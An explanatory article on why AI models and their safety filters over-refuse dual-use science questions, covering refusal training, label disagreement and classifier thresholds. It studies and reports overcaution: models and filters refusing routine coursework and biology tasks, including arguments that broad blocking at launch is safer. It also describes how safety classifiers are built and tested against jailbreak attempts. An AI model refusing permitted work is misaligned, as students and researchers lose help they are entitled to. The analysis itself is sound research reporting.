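Overrefusal can deprive students of feedback on their own work. Finding where a student's working went wrong is much of what a good tutor does, and a textbook can't do it. A student can still quickly look up basic facts, such as the definition of a k-mer or what mitochondria do, but facts that easy to find also provide almost no uplift, so withholding them prevents little misuse.

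Most models answer most basic questions. In BioTIER, the majority answered more than 98% of the harmless biology prompts. Even in 2023, *ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology* (Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered every question it was asked about a case of organophosphate poisoning, which involves the same enzyme as nerve agents. Schoolchildren are also unlikely to encounter Claude's refusals. Anthropic bars minors from Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers, and Gemini is the only chatbot available to pupils of all ages in American schools (Education Week, 2026). The high refusal rates on exam questions are therefore mainly relevant to university students who used one model, or software built on it, during one summer.

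However, a user who claims to be a student may not be one, and a real scientific background doesn't guarantee good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic released a collection of misuse cases. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* that the people involved included scientists.

This is a good reason to withhold a production method from someone who says it is for an assignment, but not to refuse a question about cell membranes. Requests from advanced courses are harder to judge, because a graduate student in toxicology or virology may need the same detail as a professional. Anthropic still sends requests in both subjects to a weaker model, and its programme for looser biology safeguards is for life science professionals, so a student on a taught course may not qualify.

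## Why does training leave the boundary unstable?

Developers teach a model when to refuse mainly by training it on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse, and the model infers the boundary from them. This works well for requests that resemble many examples of one kind. A question about dual-use science often resembles examples of both kinds, so a small change in its wording can change the model's decision.

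### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which includes plenty of chemistry and toxicology. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the simplest version, they pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the paired responses more probable. In simplified form, the quantity that Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, minimise is

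*L* = *α* × *L*(harmful) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(harmless),

where each *L* on the right measures how improbable the model finds the responses in that group. The developer chooses *α*, between 0 and 1, to set how much the refusals count. At *α* = 1, the model learns only from refusals.

OpenAI used a more elaborate version for its o3 model. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developers attach the safety policy to each request and tell a model to consult the policy, decide whether to comply, and respond. An AI judge removes unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the original request, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy without being given it.

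The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model responds to many requests, a grader gives each response a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In refusal training, the reward depends on whether the model correctly complied or refused. If the label on the pharmacology student's question about nerve agents is "answer", a refusal earns nothing. (OpenAI's later safe-completion training also rewards useful partial answers.)

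Many different patterns in a model's weights can fit the training examples and earn the rewards, yet lead to different decisions about requests that were not in the training data. The boundary depends on which of these patterns training happened to produce.

### Two wordings of the same calculation

For example, o3 fully answered the question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but it flatly refused when Yuan and colleagues reworded the question. In its written reasoning, the model treated the first version as a technical design problem and the second as a request for help with using an explosive device.

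Neither request mentioned hurting anyone, and Yuan and colleagues say both asked for exactly the same information. They blame refusal training for teaching a model when to refuse instead of what makes an answer unsafe. They show only one response to each wording, so chance may partly explain the difference. But the model's reasoning classified the request in opposite ways, as one would expect if the wording had changed its decision.

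A simple calculation shows why rewording can matter so much for one request and hardly at all for another. Suppose that a model gives each request a score *s*, which is higher the more the request resembles those it learned to refuse. A logistic curve turns this score into a chance of refusal:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

At a score of 0, the model refuses half the time. The table shows what happens when a rewording lowers the score by 1.

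| Original score | Refusal rate, original wording | Refusal rate, reworded | Chance that the two wordings get different decisions | Chance that the original wording, asked twice, gets different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 53% | 47% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The same change in score moves the refusal rate by 24 percentage points near the boundary and by about 1 point far from it. Near the boundary, repeating the question changes the decision almost as often as rewording it does.

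Making the model more confident would not fix this. If further training doubled every score, the two wordings in the first row would score 1 and −1, and the model would refuse the first 73% of the time and the second 27%. The decision would then change less often when the original wording was repeated (39% instead of 47%), but it would differ more often between the two wordings (61% instead of 53%). To make decisions reliable, training has to move the request away from the boundary or give both wordings nearly the same score. Both are hard when the training data near the boundary are sparse, contradictory or misleading.

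### Few examples near the line

Clear examples are easy to collect, but a model learns little from them about difficult cases. For example, learning to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions and to answer a request for a cake recipe teaches it almost nothing about how to treat a question on insecticide poisoning.

Training data can also lose difficult examples unintentionally. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The model wrote refusals for its own training data, and a second model checked them. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts, or 19.9%, had no acceptable refusal. The standard method silently discards such prompts, which may well be the hardest ones. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

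Training on this more complete set raised the refusal rate for manipulative political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. But it also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless but alarmingly worded questions on many subjects, from 2% to 74%, even though all the harmful training examples were about politics.

López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, wrong refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and correct refusals only from 91.9% to 87.7%. Youden's J rose from 0.59 to 0.84. The training sets were not perfectly matched, and results for one small model on politics may not carry over to chemistry. Still, once it had suitable examples, the model could evidently tell most of these prompts apart.

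Models' internal representations also provide some evidence that mistakes cluster near the boundary. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mapped how models represent different prompts internally. Prompts of a kind that models often wrongly refuse tended to lie between the harmless and harmful groups. The maps compress thousands of dimensions into two, so they may make the groups look closer than they are.

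### Labellers who disagree

More examples near the line would help less if people could not agree on how to label them. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to rate 430 requests for a demonstration that a known software flaw is real. The four-point scale measured how far a correct answer would take someone towards a working attack. Two experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a request was on the safe or the risky side of the scale.

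An 82.4% agreement rate between pairs of experts means that the experts were split on about a quarter of the requests. When three people label a request and one dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split requests is about one and a half times the share of disagreeing pairs. These experts had detailed instructions and more than five years' experience on average, while a typical labeller has less detailed instructions and less experience.

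The experts disagreed about a real risk. When Saebo and colleagues gave an AI agent demonstrations with the highest risk rating, it completed 26 of 27 attacks, compared with 15 without them. Models also had trouble separating safe requests from risky ones. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two answered some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones.

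AI labellers also disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe, and each pair disagreed on 10–20% of the answers. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement: misunderstanding of the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in people's values. In a separate set of conversations rated by people, some raters misunderstood the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user had asked for something harmful. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, and the instructions did not clearly settle whether they were right.

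Borderline prompts are especially hard to label. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) selected prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.55 between people who labelled the same prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Training another classifier on the new human labels instead of the originals still improved its accuracy score slightly, from 0.800 to 0.811, so imperfect labels can be better than the original ones.

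Conflicting labels affect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differently. Suppose that 60% of labellers would refuse a certain type of request. Fine-tuning on all their labels pushes the model towards refusing it 60% of the time (a score of about 0.4 on the logistic curve), so the model would be inconsistent because it had learned the labels accurately. In reinforcement learning, a refusal would receive an average reward of 0.6 and an answer 0.4, so the model should eventually refuse every time. But the difference in reward is only 0.2, compared with 1 if the labellers were unanimous. The push towards consistent refusal is therefore only a fifth as strong, and training may end well before the model refuses every time.

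When the people labeling a request disagree, developers often take a majority vote and give the request a single label. This hides the disagreement, but two nearly identical requests can still end up with opposite labels.

The labelling method can also change how often a model refuses benign requests without much changing how often it refuses toxic ones. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares models trained with two kinds of labels. They refused 40.5% and 45.6% of benign requests, but both refused about 85% of toxic ones. Testing only toxic requests would therefore have missed the difference. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated training runs with the same kind of label differed by only about 0.4 points.

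### Surface cues that predict the label

A model can fit its training examples by learning what makes a request harmful, or by learning which words and phrases tend to appear in refused requests. Training rewards both equally when they lead to the same decisions.

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The deception makes the request harmful, but "can you help me" and "create a video" appear in the same example and can become associated with refusal too. To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of harmful training requests, then checked how often a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused the harmless text that was left.

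| Request | Before safety training | Trained only on refusals | Trained with generic harmless examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Less specific | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Much more general | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

In the last column, refusals fell as the wording moved away from the harmful original, even though every version was harmless. The final version also needs a less detailed answer, which might be a better reason to refuse it less often, but a model that reliably distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would have answered all four.

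The type of harmless training examples mattered more than the number. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic examples with 248 made from the harmful requests. The Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with the generic examples, but only 1% after training with the matched ones. The model trained with the matched examples also complied with more harmful requests, 8.0% compared with 1.4% on one test. The researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases, and they started from models without safeguards, so commercial models are unlikely to fail this badly. The comparison still shows that a large set of harmless examples can lack the ones needed to prevent unnecessary refusals.

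The logistic curve illustrates how much a single cue can matter. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of requests to refuse and to answer, and a word appears in 40 of the first group and 2 of the second. A classifier that treats each word as independent evidence would add log(40/2), or about 3, to the score of a request containing that word. Removing the word from a request that scores 1.5 would lower the score to −1.5 and the refusal rate from 82% to 18%. If the word appeared in 40 requests of each kind, it would add nothing.

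Much of the vocabulary of toxicology and virology is likely to appear in the examples that developers label "refuse". This can be a problem even if a model doesn't react to single words. In the student cyber-defence competition, a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than a list of attack words did. Xue and colleagues similarly found that a model was more likely to refuse harmless requests if its internal representation of them was close to that of the harmless remainders.

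### Does a model refuse better if it knows the answer?

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared how a model internally represents 166 virology questions from a standard exam-style test and questions from a separate test of hazardous biology. On a two-dimensional map of the internal states of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, 43% of the virology questions lay in the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. A refusal boundary drawn around that region would also catch a lot of ordinary coursework, though the overlap might be smaller in the model's full 5,120 dimensions.

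Plain refusal training produced roughly that boundary. The model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions (58%). At any position along the main axis of the map, it was about as likely to refuse a virology question as a hazardous one.

Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, instead teaches the model the answers it must withhold. A token is a unit of text that a model reads, and a provider can reserve one that it never inserts when serving the public. The researchers first continued the model's general training on biology documents, placing the reserved token before sentences that scored as hazardous. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token and then the answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The token is absent in normal use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

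The resulting model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions (20%). It refused only about a third of those that most resembled hazardous questions, while a model given plain refusal training refused nearly all of them. The advantage was smaller when the models had to write their own answers without multiple-choice options, as the next table shows.

| | Original model | Plain refusal training | Token Inoculation |
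|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions refused | 0.5% | 94.7% | 87.9% |
| Virology questions refused | 0% | 48.2% | 30.1% |
| Virology questions answered correctly | 34.3% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.005 | 0.465 | 0.578 |

A virology student would clearly prefer the third model, though it would still refuse nearly one question in three. It also refused somewhat fewer of the hazardous questions. These results come from one training run per method.

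Other results suggest that plain refusal training is unstable from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues trained each model three times, changing only the random seed, and scored each run from 0 to 1 on a combination of safety and usefulness. On the 14-billion-parameter model, plain refusal training averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.35, while Token Inoculation averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A developer using the plain method could therefore train twice on the same data and get very different boundaries. The size of the gap between the two averages is less certain, because plain refusal training scored 0.64 on the same model in another comparison in the paper.

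A randomised test by Lee and colleagues helps to rule out the possibility that the model improved simply because it saw 2,000 more biology questions with answers. They kept the number of examples fixed and varied the share of hazardous questions that had a correct answer across five levels, from 30% to 100%. They trained five models at each level and excluded one of the 25 runs because its refusal rates fell outside set limits.

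Selectivity here is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on virology questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. The models in the table score 0.49 with plain refusal training and 0.66 with Token Inoculation. Across the 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54. This statistic is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, so 0.54 is a moderate relationship with many exceptions.

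The researchers randomised the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 correlation is between selectivity and the knowledge each model ended up with, which also depends on how well the run went. It is therefore weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment would normally provide. In a smaller test with longer answers and 15 runs, selectivity had a correlation of 0.68 with the knowledge retained and 0.52 with the assigned share of correct answers. The second figure is the fairer test of cause, and it is also positive.

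If this finding holds for larger models, removing dangerous knowledge from a model could make its refusals less precise. A model that can't tell what a dangerous answer would contain has to rely more on how the question is worded. Similarly, a teacher who knows how a poison works can judge which questions about it are safe to answer better than a librarian who doesn't.

The method has been shown to work only on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. It also requires the provider to keep the weights private, because anyone with them could supply the token. The hazard score depends on how closely a sentence matches two lists of keywords, so surface cues still influence what the model learns to withhold.

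The boundary also remained sensitive to irrelevant text. In one test, adding the token's name to each question as ordinary text raised the refusal rate on virology questions from 25% to 78%.

### Judging harm and refusing are partly separate

Inside a model, classifying a request as harmful is partly separate from refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt, both at the end of the user's request and at the end of the full prompt, which adds a few formatting tokens.

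When the model refused a harmless prompt, its internal state at the end of the request resembled its state for other harmless prompts. A few tokens later, it resembled the state for harmful prompts that the model refused. The model had apparently represented the request as harmless but was about to refuse it anyway. Harmful prompts that the model answered showed the reverse pattern.

To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated a "harm direction" from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the first point, and a "refusal direction" at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They then asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, which it should answer with "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but the refusal direction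 left it as "No".

The second half of that result is open to dispute. A reader objected to Zhao and colleagues that replying "No" is not a real refusal, because a model that refused would not answer the question at all. If so, the test may undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words that express refusal. In that case, it might make "No" more likely whatever the model had concluded about harm, which would weaken the test as evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same. The reply still fits their broader claim, because a direction that mostly produces refusing words is not a judgement of harm.

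*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same separation in other models, with distinct harm and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two were closely aligned about halfway through the model's layers and nearly unrelated in many of the later ones. When the researchers trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

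*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how the gap arises by comparing 18 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even before that training, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts using the models' internal states, and the training did not consistently make this easier. But in all 18 models, it strengthened the part of the computation that makes refusing words more likely. Safety training therefore seems mostly to teach a model how to act on a distinction it can already make.

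In six models that reason before answering, information about harm was readable throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until just before the first word of the answer. A model can therefore reason about a request at length and still decide at a single point whether to refuse, much as the logistic example assumes.

Weng and colleagues' results also complicate Zhao and colleagues' account of overrefusal. Harmless prompts that models wrongly refused had a stronger harm signal than harmless prompts they answered, but a weaker one than plainly harmful prompts. This can be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused prompts are closer to the harmless group. For example, if the harmless prompts that models answered averaged 0 on a scale of apparent harm and dangerous prompts averaged 10, a wrongly refused prompt might score 3. Both teams worked with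 open models and mostly with prompts whose harmfulness is clear, so the separation may look different for dual-use questions, where even experts disagree about the harm.

A paraphrase can therefore flip the model's response in two ways. It may change the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, or it may change only the push towards refusing. For example, suppose a student's question has a harm signal that contributes −1 to the score and familiar alarming phrases that contribute 1.5. The total is 0.5, so the model refuses 62% of the time. If the student rewords the question so that the phrases contribute only 0.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the refusal rate to 38%, although the model's estimate of the harm hasn't changed.

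Both kinds of flip look the same from outside. o3's written reasoning suggests that its judgement of the fireworks request changed, but written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what drove a decision. GPT-5.4's mistakes in the OpenSafeIntent test look more like failures to act on a recognised risk, because the model often identified the risk when asked afterwards. Training on more examples of harmful requests would do little to help a model that can already identify which requests are risky.

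## How much of the inconsistency comes from filters around the model?

In biology, most refusals researchers have traced came from a provider's filter, not the model. Filters also explain some of the week-to-week changes users notice, because a company can replace a filter without changing the model. But filters can't explain all the inconsistency, since small open models switch between refusing and answering even when researchers run them without a filter.

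These filters are safety classifiers, and a developer can turn them off while the model keeps running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters. If a model refused a biology question in one of those chats, it was presumably because of its own training.

### How developers train a filter

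Anthropic starts with written rules, which it calls a constitution, for what the classifier should block and allow. A language model then writes examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and developers train the classifier to tell them apart. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain only the classifier. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5's biology filter in the summer of 2026. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and then produced new training data.

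According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype filter withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get round it but often blocked harmless requests. An updated version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says that these refusals and a 23% increase in computation still limited where the company could use the system.

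A classifier can read the user's request, the model's answer, or both together. Anthropic found that a classifier that read both more than halved successful attacks by human testers, because some answers look harmful only when read with the question. But it used 50% more computing power, so the company split the work into two stages. The first classifier uses little computing power and checks every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more computing power. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

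In the newer system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the main model as it works, which takes little compute. According to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU), the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system refuses 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. In a million exchanges, the probe would flag about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, compared with about 3,800 refusals at the earlier rate. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the same two-stage design in the security filter for Claude Opus 5.

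The system could still refuse a biologist far more than 0.05% of the time, because most exchanges have nothing to do with biology. If 1% of exchanges concerned biology and all the refusals were among those, the system would refuse 5% of them.

### What moving the threshold does

A classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

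Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that retraining raises the harmful average to 4. The table shows the two kinds of error.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Original | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
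| Original | 3 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Retrained | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If the pharmacology student's question about nerve agents scores 1.5, the original classifier blocks it at a threshold of 1 and allows it at 2. Changing the threshold would look to the student like a change in the model, even though the model is the same.

Raising the original threshold from 1 to 2 cuts wrong blocks by about 86%, but the classifier then misses seven times as many harmful requests. Retraining the classifier achieves the same cut without causing it to miss more harmful requests. A developer can also narrow the rules to permit some requests it used to count as harmful.

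Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, and could have involved all of these changes. The company says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research. But the announcement doesn't report how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive standard.

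### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. A private company can't easily write rules for this subject because much of the knowledge is secret. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency chose a list it could share without revealing classified information.

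Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company used more than 300 of them and avoided real conversations to protect users' privacy. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

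These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 80 right, so the test can't rule out a false-positive rate of a few per cent. Because weapons builders are so rare, even that rate would mean nearly all flags were wrong.

Real conversations proved harder for the classifier. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

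When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was experimental and monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic for misuse. A classifier that only monitors can wrongly flag a nuclear engineering student's question without the student noticing, but if it can also block the answer, the same mistake becomes overrefusal.

### Did the filter refuse, or the model?

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the filters around it. The test gives biology tasks to AI agents, which are models that can open files and run software. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that hide a hazard. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom researcher might. In one fictional task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the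 attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin.

The researchers tested ten models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times. They could tell a provider's block from a refusal written by the model because a block leaves a recognisable message in the log.

Agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of those with a hidden hazard, depending on the combination. In most combinations, the filter caused more refusals than the model did. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%, so the filter caused about nine in ten of those refusals. Removing the filter might not prevent all of them, because the model never responded to the blocked tasks and might have declined some itself.

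Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Youden's J would be below zero for those combinations, which is worse than refusing at random. The tasks partly explain this, since the experts wrote the hazardous ones to avoid alarming words, while many routine ones mention pathogens or toxins. Wintermute and colleagues also say a developer could reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. But a determined attacker would avoid alarming words too, and many biologists need them for their work.

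The two refusal rates rose together across the 16 combinations, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the systems were reacting to the surface text of the request in both sets. Even the hazardous tasks contained technical phrases such as "protein expression" that a filter might associate with danger.

The correlation alone is weak evidence for this. A stricter company's filter would refuse more of both kinds of task even if it assessed the biology perfectly. The 16 combinations are also far from independent, because eight of them used Claude models. The better evidence is that filters blocked many routine tasks and let through many hazards that an agent could find only by analysing a file. Anthropic's filters do read attached files, but a filter can read a protein sequence without identifying what the protein does.

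The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5's filter again blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself rejected another 20%. That was a third of the routine tasks that reached the model, compared with about 7% when it was asked to do the work. Mentioning a possible biosecurity concern in the prompt evidently makes the model more likely to reject routine tasks.

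GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. That is two to nine more correct refusals in 138 runs (46 tasks, three runs each). Wintermute and colleagues expect developers to move from screening words to using agents that reason about the biology, though they call these results preliminary. So far, the disadvantages of asking for a judgement have outweighed the safety gain for GPT-5.5's users. A fairer test would let every task reach the model, but outside researchers can't arrange that without the provider's help.

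### Why answers change when the model doesn't

Companies update filters on their own schedule. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic could send requests from people building other AI systems to a weaker model without telling them, Fortune (2026) reports. Someone who got a poor answer had no way to know that a different model had written it. Within days, after complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic began showing these users when a request went to the weaker model.

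An update can also reach some users before others. Anthropic applied the August biology update to its own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a while, two companies using Fable 5 could have had different biology filters because they bought access in different places.

Within one conversation, an earlier message can affect the answer to a later one. After a filter switches a user to a weaker model, the app stays on that model until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation at that point, the filter may trigger again, even on a harmless question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is factoring signals about how much it trusts an account into its filters.

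These changes make it hard for outsiders to explain a sudden jump in refusals, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. They need to know whether the model or a filter refused, as well as which model they tested.

### Stronger models get stricter filters

A more capable model could give an attacker more help, so developers add safeguards. A newer model may therefore not refuse less, even if it understands users' questions better. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone acquire a weapon.

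Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said its older biology filter, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, might no longer be enough. Well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research, and models had become better at real scientific work. For example, the underlying model was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, though Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

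The table shows how Anthropic's treatment of biology changed over the next few months.

| Model in 2026 | Biology requests the filter targets | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June | Most biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5, July | A narrower set, as for Opus 4.8 | None |
| Fable 5 after the update, August | Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 |
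| Opus 5.5, September | Similar to Fable 5 | Opus 5 |

Fable 5's filters, which also cover computer security and attempts to copy the model's abilities, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but most sessions aren't about biology. On tasks closer to the filters' subjects, the rate was much higher. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that they triggered on 42% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, compared with 5% for Opus 5. This fits Anthropic's own estimate, which Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* quotes, that Opus 5's filters would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. (The August cut in Fable 5's biology switches was also about 85%, but it is a separate figure.)

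Opus 5.5 then reversed the trend for biologists. According to its system card, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave it Fable 5's expanded biology safeguards anyway. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic had been somewhat uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic therefore applies the stricter filter to models that may be close to the CB-2 threshold, as well as to those that cross it.

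A toxicologist who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in September could therefore have lost the model's help overnight. Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples, and Bede Constantinides quotes the resulting notice on bede.im, which says that the model is "more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result". The refusal cost about half as much as a complete answer from DeepSeek. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before any answer appears, and says that charging for them helps to disrupt coordinated attacks.

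Anthropic says it charges for these blocks because biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Yet Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) attributes the change to the filter. Anthropic's claim and these results can both be accurate, because some of SecureBio's prompts may fall within the filter's intended scope, where Anthropic doesn't count a block as a false positive. Anthropic may also calculate its rate over all traffic.

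The filter also explains how Opus 5.5 could do so badly on SecureBio's prompts when Anthropic reported in its system card that the model rarely over-refused. Retraining the model to be less cautious would do little for these users, because the filter would still block the same requests.

### The case for blocking too much at launch

Anthropic mainly argues that releasing Fable 5 with a broad filter, which it could narrow later, was better than delaying the model for everyone. Biologists would have gained nothing from a delay, because their flagged questions went to Opus 4.8, the model they would have been using during the delay. This argument is fairly convincing for people using Anthropic's apps, but weaker for customers whose own software had no fallback and returned a refusal.

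A wide margin also protects against attackers who disguise their requests. In the earlier example, suppose a disguise lowers a harmful request's score by 1. The original classifier then misses 50% of disguised requests at a threshold of 2, but only 15.9% at a threshold of 1. The lower threshold also blocks seven times as many harmless requests. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably defeat the safeguards, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

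Anthropic can also point to actual misuse, such as that by the scientists it blocked, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports. The weakest part of its case is the assumption that blocking more harmless research catches more dangerous research. This is true when the filter can detect differences between the two, as in the calculation above. But in BioSecBench-Refusal, even the strictest combination missed at least 38% of the hidden hazards, and stricter combinations refused more ordinary work. A broad filter is easier to justify as a stopgap while a developer builds a better one than as a permanent substitute for recognising the hazard.

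## What makes refusals more consistent?

Improving a filter prevents only the refusals that the filter causes. To make the model's own decisions more consistent, a developer has to change its training. The best-documented attempt is safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025.

### How safe-completion training works

GPT-5's safety training began much as o3's did, with examples in which a model consults the written policy before answering. But while o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to respond in one of three ways. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, the model gives a safe completion, which covers the subject in general terms and leaves out actionable details. If even partial help would break the policy, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests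 a safer alternative.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, two graders score each response from 0 to 1. One score, *s*, is for safety, and it falls as a breach of the policy becomes more serious. The other, *h*, is for helpfulness, and a response can earn it by doing the task or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*.

The table shows how this could work for the question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The scores are illustrative.

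| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
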